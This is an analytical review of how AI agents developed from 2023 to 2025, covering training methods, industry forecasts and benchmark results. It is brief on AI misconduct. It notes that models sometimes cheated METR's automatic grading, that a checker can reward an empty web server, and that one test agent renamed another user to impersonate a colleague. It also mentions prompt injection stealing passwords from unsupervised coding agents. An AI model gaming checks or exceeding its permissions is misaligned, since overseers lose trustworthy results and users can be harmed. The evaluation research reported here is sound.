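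The results in hacking competitions were similar. With up to 30 rounds of tool use and ten attempts at each challenge, GPT-4o solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at university level and 1% at professional level. OpenAI noted that the model often started with a reasonable strategy but often did not switch to another when that one failed. The ARC Evals team had described almost the same behaviour in GPT-4 the year before.

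METR also tested GPT-4o on 86 longer tasks in programming, research and computer use, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. But GPT-4o beat GPT-4 Turbo, an intermediate version, on 21 of 22 medical tests, so a model could evidently become better at answering questions without becoming a better agent. The results did not refute Siqi Chen and Mowshowitz, who had expected better agents from the much larger GPT-5, but there was little sign so far that agents would improve just because chatbots did.

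### From prompting a model to training it on tasks

Because AutoGPT's loop left the model itself unchanged, GPT-4 began its hundredth job with the same habits as its first.

Those habits came largely from text that people had written for others to read. A published program, for example, does not include the two hours its author spent looking in the wrong file. Aschenbrenner asked in a footnote why a model would have learned to reason for a month, or to correct itself along the way, when almost nobody posts a record of all their thoughts over a month of work. He concluded that teaching models to do this would take "a new kind of training", perhaps a small amount of reinforcement learning.

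Reinforcement learning on tasks works roughly like this:

1. Developers collect tasks whose results a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or faulty code with tests.
2. The model attempts each task several times. The software chooses tokens with some randomness, so the attempts differ.
3. The checking program scores every attempt.
4. The training software adjusts the model's parameters. Tokens from attempts that scored above average become more likely, and tokens from attempts that scored below average become less likely.
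5. The adjusted model attempts more tasks, and the process repeats.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two of them pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt is 0.75 above the average and each failed one is 0.25 below it, and these differences set the direction and size of the adjustment. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described a version of this method when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Its version also divides each difference by the spread of the scores.

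Every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit, including tokens from pointless steps. But over many thousands of tasks, pointless steps appear in failures at least as often as in successes. Useful habits, such as rerunning the tests after an edit or trying another file when the first looks fine, appear more often in successes, so the training strengthens them. Nobody has to write examples of how to recover from a mistake, because the model makes its own mistakes and recovers from them in some attempts. That is how developers got round the problem in the chess example given in defence of LeCun. Under Miranda's two-state formula, learning to recover can let a long job succeed even if the model makes just as many errors.

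GPT-4o's results illustrate two limits of the method. First, if every attempt at a task fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. GPT-4o failed all 100 replication trials, so training on those tasks alone would have achieved little, and developers would have had to start with easier ones. Second, the scoring program rewards whatever it accepts, so a model trained on GPT-4o's web-server task would have learned that an empty server is good enough. The method therefore works much better for mathematics and programming, where checks are fairly reliable, than for jobs like the Lisbon hotel comparison.

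The public turning point was o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so it could try an approach, find a problem and start again. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

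The preview could not browse the web, so o1 was not yet an agent. *Agents Ascendant*, a review of 2024, describes it as working through prompts with "agentic loops", but the steps in those loops were text the model generated. Still, o1 showed that training could teach a model to keep going and correct itself, which developers had mostly failed to achieve in two years of prompting. Developers could then apply the same training to tasks with tools, where an attempt includes searches, edits and error messages as well as reasoning.

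Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits Aschenbrenner with predicting a kind of model that did not yet exist, since o1 thinks for longer, as he had hoped future models would. Aschenbrenner deserves somewhat less credit because he had worked at OpenAI until that spring and wrote himself that people were working on the problem. Dubach allows for this inside knowledge but argues that even the labs had not agreed on the approach by then. However, Suleyman had already named combining language models with reinforcement learning as a major focus in July 2023. Both men identified what was missing better than most people who had written about AutoGPT, but their dates were guesses about how long it would take to develop.

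### Computer use, and Herd's explanation for the delay

Aschenbrenner's third missing ability appeared in October 2024, when Anthropic released computer use for its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text. The scaffold carries out the action and sends a new screenshot. This made Claude a computer-use agent that could in principle operate any program without needing a special connection to each service like those on the first R1.

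Anthropic called the feature experimental, as Lazzaro noted, and its results justified the label. Anthropic reported a success rate of 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop computer tasks, while the next best system scored 7.8%.

Seth Herd had expected an internet full of busy bots by about April 2024. Around the end of that year, Herd wrote that progress had been "a bit slower than I expected" for two main reasons. One was that models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than Herd had assumed. People do much of their careful thinking without writing it down, so ordinary training text contains too little of it for a model to learn from. Models needed special training, as in o1 and R1, to make up for this.

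The other reason was web pages, an obstacle Herd had not expected. Pages consist of code that a language model should be able to read, but the code is often messy, and developers spent much of their time working around pages their agents had misread. Newer systems such as Claude's computer use avoided the problem by looking at a picture of the page. Herd added that companies had been more interested in building better models than better agents.

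The first explanation is the most convincing, and it goes against Herd's original argument that a loop would supply much of what the model lacked. Difficulty with web pages cannot fully explain the failures, because GPT-4o also failed at tasks that could be done by typing commands. The point about investment is partly fair. AutoGPT's company had raised $12 million and Cognition had $21 million when it launched Devin, while Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI. But if agents failed mainly because models could not reason through a long task, money spent on models also helped agents.

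Herd still thought that agents built on language models would probably be the first dangerous AGIs. Herd expected progress to speed up now that reasoning models were available and the largest companies were turning to agents, and believed that most people building or funding agents now agreed.

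## What was forecast for 2025, by believers and doubters

In January 2025 the heads of several technology companies said that agents would start doing real work that year. They had more evidence than the enthusiasts of 2023, because o1 had shown that a model could learn through training to correct itself, and Claude could operate a desktop computer, though badly. Their forecasts varied more than the slogan "the year of agents" suggests.

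### Altman's sentence and its headlines

The most quoted forecast for 2025 is one sentence in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), a long personal essay about ChatGPT's first two years and Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI. Altman wrote, around 6 January, that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies".

Company output is the hardest of the four thresholds of arrival to meet, but Altman committed himself to very little. He wrote "we believe" and "may", and "first" means that a few agents at a few companies would be enough. He could drop the hedges when he wanted to, since in the sentence just before he was "now confident" that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. If "may" meant a one-in-three chance, such agents would probably not appear in 2025, and their absence would not show that he had misjudged the odds. Still,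 he was a chief executive writing a New Year essay, and he presumably wanted readers to take the possibility seriously.

Many readers saw a firmer version of Altman's forecast. VentureBeat (2025) wrote in a subheading that agents "will join the workforce this year", and the Indian broadcaster NDTV (2025) also used "will" at the start of its report. Both quoted Altman's original "may" further down. HR Grapevine's *We could be working alongside virtual employees by the end of 2025* (2025) kept the doubt in its headline but called the agents employees. All three led with agents joining the workforce and left company output for later, although output is the measurable part of the forecast.

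### OpenAI's year of agents

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, made a more modest forecast on 21 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He thought that in 2025 ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you". His examples were filling in forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he said, "We're going to be able to do that, no question." These are bounded tasks, though he did not specify how often ChatGPT would succeed or how closely the user would have to watch.

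The headline of Axios' *OpenAI product chief says world is "on the verge" of AI agents* (2025) quotes Weil. Two days later, Axios published a fuller account as *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025), but none of the remarks it quotes include that slogan.

On 23 January, the day OpenAI released a computer-use agent called Operator, the company's president, Greg Brockman, described the product in a post and added "2025 is the year of agents", as the newsletter The Current (2025) shows. He didn't specify a task or a success rate. If he meant only that agent products would exist and people would use them, Operator's release had already partly fulfilled the forecast. Users still had to enter passwords and payment details themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that every task in the launch demonstrations was already easy without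 an agent.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, explained the slogan's origin in remarks reported by TelecomTalk. OpenAI had a list of five steps towards AGI, and it associated chatbots with 2023, reasoning with 2024 and agents with 2025. It started talking about a year of agents in the second half of 2024, before the rest of the industry took up the term. The slogan was therefore partly a product schedule, and a company has much more control over when it releases an agent than over whether the agent works. Friar defined agents as AI that can "do work independently for you" and denied that OpenAI was selling something it did not yet have.

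Like the headline writers, Weil had dropped his "I think" by 11 March. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025* (2025), he told a conference in Las Vegas, "This is the year", and said users could have ChatGPT "go off and do a bunch of work", a much larger promise than a restaurant booking.

### Benioff's digital workers

Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and had recently begun selling agents. At Davos he told the chief executives in the audience that they would be the last to lead all-human workforces, and that "from this point forward" they would manage "digital workers" too. He expected the digital workers to support employees rather than replace them, according to Burleigh (2025), in *Marc Benioff says that from now on CEOs will no longer lead*.

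Calling software a worker does not show that it can do a worker's job. Burleigh recalls that Lattice, which makes personnel software, announced in 2024 that it would give digital workers official employee records, goals and a manager. Lattice dropped the plan after three days of complaints.

Benioff also gave a number and a deadline, which hardly anyone else did. In September 2024 he said that Salesforce wanted "a billion agents with our customers in the next 12 months", as Fortune (2024) reported. By Davos, Burleigh described this as a goal for the coming year, which would move the deadline from September 2025 to January 2026. The American Bazaar later reported that about 5,000 customers were using the agents and that Benioff considered the company on track. Spread across those customers, a billion agents would be 200,000 each. Whether that is absurd depends on what counts as one agent.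 A shop whose customer-service program holds 200,000 conversations could report either one agent or 200,000. The target measures use, so meeting it would not show that the agents finished their tasks.

His phrase "digital labor revolution" comes from Salesforce's February 2025 earnings release. In it, he said that no company was better placed to lead customers through this revolution, and that Salesforce's products were "already delivering unprecedented levels of productivity" for thousands of companies (Salesforce, 2025). That would pass the company output threshold, but he credited the whole product range, including ordinary databases and applications. On the call with investors, he promised that "we're going to deliver the digital labor revolution" (CRN, *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings*, 2025). Elsewhere he estimated that companies would deploy $3 trillion to $12 trillion of digital labour,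 including robots, but he gave no date in the remarks that The American Bazaar quotes.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes poor agents in 2025 and very capable ones soon afterwards. In mid-2025, personal assistants look impressive in demonstrations but are unreliable, while more specialised coding agents begin to change programmers' work. The leading AI company then uses its agents to speed up its own research, and the better agents that result speed it up further. By 2027 the agents can do the work of the company's best programmers, and then of its researchers.

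A botched restaurant booking in 2025 would therefore fit the scenario, but slow progress in coding would count against it, because the later acceleration depends on agents that can do AI research. Dwarkesh Patel raised this idea with Andrej Karpathy in their October interview, asking him to imagine a million copies of a coding agent inside an AI company, all looking for small improvements.

Karpathy doubted it because agents had recently been little help to him in writing nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone of about 8,000 lines. The program spreads training over eight chips, and he had written his own routine to synchronize their results, but the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He told Patel that models were weak at "code that has never been written before", which is what AI research mostly needs. This was a serious objection to the scenario's dates, though it came from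 one unusual project and concerned the models of autumn 2025.

### Marcus on dates and on limits

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, published 25 predictions for the year on 1 January 2025. In *Review of past predictions*, he sorted them by confidence, which few other forecasters did. He had high confidence that agents would be endlessly hyped but remain "far from reliable", except perhaps for a few narrow uses. He was equally confident that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and probably less than 5%. With medium confidence, he expected companies to keep experimenting with AI but to be tentative about using it in their regular operations.

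These predictions were fairly safe. An agent that finishes 70% of its bounded tasks would pass that threshold easily, yet many customers would call it far from reliable. Marcus did not specify whether programming was a narrow use, so it is unclear whether good coding agents would have counted against him. Ten percent of the American workforce is about 17 million people. Agents could have changed the output of many companies without replacing nearly that many workers, so Marcus and Altman could both have been right.

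Marcus (2025) made a riskier forecast in mid-January. He wrote that "this time I think the hype is right", at least in the long run, because companies would eventually have armies of agents worth trillions of dollars. But he said this would not happen in 2025 or the next two years, and "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases". He expected only demos in 2025. He argued that a reliable agent needs common sense, sound reasoning and enough insight into its user to infer what the user wants, and that nobody had a principled way to stop language models from making things up.

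Marcus (2025) turned from the date to the technology in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, written in about August. He recalled that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the *Financial Times* in January that AI would match "a PhD student or an early degree professional" that year. Marcus thought such promises were bound to fail because language models mimic the words people use when they do a task, without understanding the task. In his view, a model has no concept of what it means to delete a database, so it may delete one by mistake if the words it happens to mimic lead it to. Over many steps, such errors eventually make it fail. He wrote, "I seriously doubt that LLMs will ever yield the substrate we need," and recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

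In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, published in January 2026, Newport reported that Marcus had told him language models would never be capable of delivering on the promises made for agents. The word "never" is from Newport's paraphrase, and the only words he quotes from Marcus are "They’re building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools." In his own writing, Marcus expressed strong doubt, so the retelling left out a hedge, much as had happened with Altman.

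Marcus's argument from mimicry best fits models like GPT-4, which learned mainly from human text. Reinforcement learning on tasks trains a model to do whatever succeeds, including recovering from mistakes in ways no person wrote down. That may not produce understanding in his sense, but the four thresholds depend only on what agents get done. His claim about the ceiling is also hard to test, because every agent already combines a neural network with ordinary code. If one became reliable with the help of search programs and automatic checks, he could call it neurosymbolic and say the language model alone had not been enough.

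### Karpathy's decade of agents

When Karpathy spoke to Patel, he could not remember who had called 2025 the year of agents, only that it had annoyed him. He used Claude and Codex daily and called them "extremely impressive", but he expected it to take a decade to build an agent that someone would hire in place of an employee or intern.

One missing ability was continual learning, which Karpathy compared to sleep. During the day a person builds up something like a context window, and at night the brain distils part of it into lasting memory. A language model has no such stage and starts every session with the same parameters. Suppose a shop tells its agent on Monday that a manager must approve refunds above €500. The agent can follow the rule on Tuesday if the scaffold has saved it and puts it back into the prompt. But after six months, a human clerk would also have a feel for which refund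 requests were suspicious, and much of that is hard to write down. Karpathy suggested that developers might give each user a small set of extra parameters that training could adjust.

In OpenAI's early years, Andrej Karpathy had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with no knowledge of language and pressed keys more or less at random, so it hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. He now thought the project had come "way too early". By 2025 developers were training such agents on top of language models, which already knew what a form or a button was for. This was real progress, but he still did not think the agents could use a computer well enough to do a job.

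He based his other argument, about reliability, on five years of running Tesla's self-driving work. In about 2014 he had taken a faultless ride round Palo Alto in a car from Waymo, Google's self-driving project, and concluded that the technology was nearly ready, but it took far longer than he expected. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In his experience, "every single nine is the same amount of work." He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines while he was there.

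At that rate, each nine takes 20 to 30 months, so going from 90% to 99.999%, which adds four nines, would take about seven to ten years. Karpathy did not do this calculation, and his figure for Tesla was vague. He said his estimate came from averaging his experience over 15 years in AI, and that "it just feels like a decade to me".

The march through the nines can also look much more encouraging, because each extra nine of reliability per step lets an agent do jobs about ten times as long, even if it never repairs an error. The same amount of work would then keep multiplying the length of job by ten. How many nines an agent needs also depends on how much harm a mistake does. A first draft that somebody will read anyway may be useful at 90% reliability. Karpathy thought serious software needed reliability closer to that of self-driving cars, because one security hole can expose the personal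 data of millions of people.

Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving had gone into perception and common sense, which language models already partly provide. He also argued that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost, but thought the models still had too many gaps for their existing perception and common sense to help much.

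Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had made the long list of agent forecasts in 2023, thought a decade was much too long. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, he agreed that calling 2025 the year of agents was "at least premature", though people could defend the claim for coding. He suggested that 2026 might be the right year, if people got a lot of value from agents across a variety of tasks that year. He thought missing context and awkward details of computer use held agents back more than low intelligence did, and that much of this looked quickly solvable if people put in the work.

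Karpathy and Mowshowitz disagreed mainly about the pace of progress. Karpathy expected AI to change about as much from 2025 to 2035 as it had from 2015 to 2025. Mowshowitz found this hard to believe because investment had grown so much and AI was already speeding up AI research. Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, later ones may take less time because many more people and machines may be working on them.

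The press also played down Karpathy's hedges. *As workers fear for AI job cuts* (Coacci, 2025) ran under a headline saying that agents would take a decade "before they even work". Karpathy had said "they just don't work", but he was explaining why Patel could not yet replace an employee with an agent. The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away* grouped him with critics who consider language models "fundamentally limited", although it quoted him as calling the problems tractable.

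### Date, ceiling and economic effect

Marcus and Karpathy both rejected the claim that 2025 would be the year of agents, and their dates for general-purpose agents were fairly close. But Marcus doubted that such agents could be built on language models, while Karpathy expected that the AI of 2035 would most likely still be a giant neural network trained in much the same way, with some parts added. If agents built on language models became good employees in 2033, Karpathy would have been roughly right, while Marcus would have been right only about the date.

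| | Agents in 2025 | Can language models be the foundation? | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | The first may join the workforce | Yes, by implication | Agents may change companies' output in 2025 |
| Weil | ChatGPT does errands | Yes, at least for errands | No specific forecast |
| Benioff | Companies already have digital workers | Yes, by implication | $3–12 trillion of digital labour, undated |
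| *AI 2027* | Unreliable assistants, useful coding agents | Yes, with much of the research done by agents | Very large within a few years |
| Marcus | Hyped and unreliable outside narrow uses | He seriously doubts it | Trillions of dollars eventually |
| Karpathy | Impressive tools, but not employees | Yes, after about a decade of work | Gradual, with no visible jump in growth |

Karpathy's economic forecast is the most unusual, because he did not expect even AGI to cause a sudden jump in growth. He had looked for the effects of computers and the iPhone in GDP figures and could not find them. He argued that new technologies spread so slowly that their effects blend into existing growth. If he is right, an unchanged growth rate would be poor evidence that agents do not work.

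He thought call centres would show an effect first, since the work is digital, repetitive and done in short pieces. He imagined AI taking 80% of the calls, while people handled the rest and each supervised about five AIs. Even then he would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, in case the companies hired some of their staff back.

### What the forecasters had to gain

Nearly all the believers were selling something. Brockman's post advertised a product released that day, and Benioff made his largest claims to investors. Altman wrote in his essay that OpenAI had not expected to need "such a crazy amount of capital". Qualcomm, which makes chips for running AI on people's own devices, sponsored the Davos session where Weil spoke. Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang also called 2025 "the year of AI agents"; he runs Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. Karpathy told Patel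 that a lot of the over-prediction was "honestly just fundraising", and some of it a way to turn attention into money.

These interests are a reason to expect exaggeration, but they do not make a forecast false. People inside the companies also had information that outsiders lacked. Weil said "no question" about restaurant bookings two days before OpenAI released Operator, so he had probably seen it book a restaurant.

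Doubters had interests too. Marcus's newsletter depends on paying readers, and he was asking investors to move money to the approach he had recommended for years, which he guessed received about 1% of the total. Karpathy had less at stake because he had left OpenAI and was building an education company, but he had a reputation for sober judgement to protect.

A speaker's motives matter less when the forecast is specific. Anyone who distrusted Weil could ask ChatGPT to book a table and check whether the restaurant had the reservation.

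## What agents could and could not do in 2025

Many programmers began using coding agents every day in 2025, but agents meant for general computer work still failed at tasks most people find easy. The same companies often built both kinds from closely related models, so model quality cannot fully explain the difference.

### Coding agents

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as the second item in an announcement about a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) nonetheless calls its release the most impactful event of the year. A programmer types a request into a text window, and Claude reads the project's files, edits them, runs the result and uses any errors to decide what to change next. In May, OpenAI launched a version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers, and Google launched a similar product, Jules.

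By 2 December, Anthropic credited Claude Code with $1 billion in run-rate revenue, which is current sales projected over a full year, or about $83 million a month. Starring AutoGPT on GitHub was free, whereas heavy users of Claude Code paid up to $200 a month and could cancel, so the revenue is much better evidence that people found the product useful. METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub at about 4% in February 2026. A commit is a saved set of changes, which may be large or trivial, so this share measures use rather than value.

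These products run the same kind of loop as AutoGPT. Willison credits much of the improvement to reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. A model trained this way can trace an error message back through layers of code to its cause. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in the records of failed runs. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in only 2 of 32. o1's most common fault was giving up too early, which happened in 16 of its failures, although it was failing at harder tasks than GPT-4 was.

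By default, most coding agents still ask for approval before almost every action, as AutoGPT did in its normal mode. Users can turn this off, but the agent might then delete their files or follow a prompt injection that steals their passwords. Willison turns it off all the time. Nothing has gone wrong yet, which worries him because people who get away with a risk tend to stop taking it seriously. Agents that run on a company's servers avoid part of this risk because they can't damage the user's computer. Nobody has to watch them work, though a programmer still has to judge the result. Willison often starts several of them from his phone and later reviews the changes they propose.

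### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Kevin Weil had promised that ChatGPT would run errands. OpenAI released two products for this in 2025, Operator in January and ChatGPT agent in July. OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator completed 38.1% of the tasks on OSWorld, the desktop benchmark on which Claude had scored 14.9% the previous October. Epoch AI, a research group, later put the best score at a little over 40%. People complete about 73% of these tasks, with a median time of under two minutes.

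That was fast progress, but the products were still not convenient. If an agent fails at more than half of its two-minute jobs, checking its work can easily take longer than doing the jobs by hand. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, describes ChatGPT agent spending 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Inaccurate mouse clicks may have been one cause. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that OSWorld's makers traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks. A click that misses a menu by a few pixels may leave the page unchanged and produce no error message, so the model is likely to try the same thing again.

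### METR's time horizon

A score of 40% on OSWorld and a score of 40% on a coding benchmark do not mean the same thing, because one list of tasks may be much harder than the other. Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a common unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. They measured it as follows:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks against the clock. The team averages the times of the successful attempts, and uses estimates for tasks without a reliable time.
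2. Each agent attempts every task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The team fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve.

The original set had 170 tasks. In one that takes a person three seconds, the agent picks out the script from a list of four file names. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes. Another task takes 56 minutes and involves working out the rules for converting data from one format to another, then writing a program to do the conversion. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program 30-fold, where the program tests trading strategies.

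The curve has a simple formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.83, which gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of success on a five-minute task and a 26% chance on an eight-hour one.

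METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* clarifies that a time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent works alone. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

GPT-5 did not have even odds on every task of about that length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the only cause of failure, as in the compounding formula, it should have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Some tasks evidently required something GPT-5 could not do, so running it again would not have helped.

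These are METR's readings under its original method, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes | 4 to 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 28 minutes to 1 h 34 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 48 minutes to 2 h 45 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min |
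| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min |

The horizon grew more than fiftyfold in 32 months, doubling about every five and a half months. Kwa and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, with signs of faster growth since 2024. GPT-5 met the bounded tasks threshold for self-contained programming jobs of up to about two hours, because it finished more than half of them without help.

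Reliability improved much less in the second half of the year. The 80% horizon was 26 minutes for GPT-5, about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, only 27 minutes for Opus 4.5. On the fitted curves, Opus 4.5 had a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task, compared with 26% for GPT-5, but its 91% chance on a five-minute task was slightly lower than GPT-5's.

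*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* had found that the tasks agents could complete 80% of the time were a quarter to a sixth as long as those they could complete half the time. From this, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) derived a rule of thumb that if an agent can do a task half the time now, agents will do it 80% of the time in 14 months, after the length of tasks they can handle has doubled twice. For Opus 4.5 the gap was nearly elevenfold, so by the same reasoning users would have to wait longer than 14 months for 80% reliability.

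The estimate for Opus 4.5 is also the least certain. The original set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, too few to determine the upper end of the curve. According to a note from METR (2026), the true figure could have been three and a half hours or six and a half. When METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in early 2026, the estimate for GPT-5 rose to 3 hours 34 minutes and the one for GPT-4 fell to three and a half minutes. The mix of tasks therefore affects the estimates considerably, but not enough to put the growth in doubt.

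A bigger limitation is that nearly all the tasks are software tasks. Horizons for science questions and mathematics contests were similar in 2025, at 50 to 200 minutes, but METR found that horizons for operating a computer through a screen or browser were about 50 times shorter. That would make them one to four minutes, which fits the scores on OSWorld.

The tasks are also tidier than most work, with complete instructions and a program to mark the result. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had the right to review before publication, METR noted that agents able to solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. The automatic marking also needs human supervision, because models sometimes cheated. If METR had counted those attempts as successes, the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been 3 hours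 50 minutes.

### A simulated office

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built an imaginary software company to test agents on less tidy work, and later added results for models from 2025. The agent gets a computer and access to the company's code, documents, project plans and chat system. Its colleagues, played by a version of Claude, have names, jobs and information it may need. The 175 tasks include programming, managing projects, filling in spreadsheets and dealing with staff. Each task has several checkpoints worth points, and the agent completes the task only if it passes every checkpoint.

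The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks, at an average cost of about $4 each. With partial credit, it scored 39.3%. This score is the average of the completion rate and the share of points earned, so the agent must have earned about 48% of all points. On the tasks it did not complete, it earned only about a quarter of the points. A person taking over a failed task would therefore usually have had most of the work still to do.

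Agents did worse at administration and finance than at software engineering, even though most people would find the administrative and financial tasks easier. In one task, the agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom to introduce itself to next. Alex named Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent treated the task as finished and did not contact her. Another agent could not find the right person in the chat system, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name. In many tasks that involved the document system, the agent could not close a welcome message that covered the page.

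Xu and colleagues did not test people, so we don't know how far 30% is below a competent employee's score. They also tested only two scaffolds. The first read web pages as text and had more trouble with the welcome message than the second, which viewed pages as images. With GPT-4o, the first scaffold completed 8.6% of tasks and the second, in which several agents shared the work, completed 4.0%. The second scaffold's main agent handed web browsing to a helper that often ran out of steps. When the main agent sent it back with a new plan, the helper often failed to resume where it had stopped. AutoGPT's helpers had caused similar problems.

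### The Remote Labor Index

Xu's tasks were small pieces of a job, but the Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025, used whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of the projects from freelancers on Upwork. The median project cost $200, and all 240 cost about $144,000 in total.

People judged the results because no program could reliably tell whether a floor plan matched a sketch or a logo looked professional. Three evaluators voted on each submission and agreed 94.4% of the time. The team had first tried detailed marking schemes, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional standard.

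The best agent was Manus, a general-purpose agent from a start-up, which succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7%, ChatGPT agent 1.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. These counts are too small for the ranking to mean much. GPT-5 did better when it typed commands than when it operated a screen, but only by four projects to two.

Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for, and a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Many of these faults would be obvious to anyone who looked at the result, but the agents were bad at checking pictures, sound and interactive work. They did best at jobs such as sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

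The length of the projects explains only part of the failure. For a software task of 11.5 hours, the median length in the index, GPT-5's curve gives a success rate of about 21%, compared with the 1.7% it achieved on the freelance work. The rest of the gap must come from the kind of work and the stricter judging. The index also leaves out back-end development, the part of a website's programming that users do not see, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a browser. It therefore misses some of the work that agents did best, so 2.5% is probably too low an estimate for freelance work as a whole. Even so, agents were far from completing most professional projects.

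### The developers who slowed down

A coding agent that can finish a task alone may still not save an expert any time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The study ran from February to June 2025, and most programmers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

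The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast time savings of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings showed that when the programmers could use AI, they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers, reviewing them and doing nothing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. In October, Karpathy told Patel that agents were very good at "boilerplate", the routine code that is common on the internet. These tasks probably involved less of it than most programming does.

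At about the same time, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of nearly an hour. The two results are easier to reconcile because time horizons are based on how long tasks take newcomers, while the trial tested maintainers. In a smaller test by Kwa and colleagues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. At that rate, a task that takes a newcomer an hour might take a maintainer between 3 and 12 minutes, which leaves little time to explain the job to an agent and check its answer.

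The trial was small, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower. It tested AI as an assistant to experts working on code they knew well, so it does not show that coding agents slowed down programmers in general. Becker and colleagues thought that work on small new projects or unfamiliar code might go much faster with AI.

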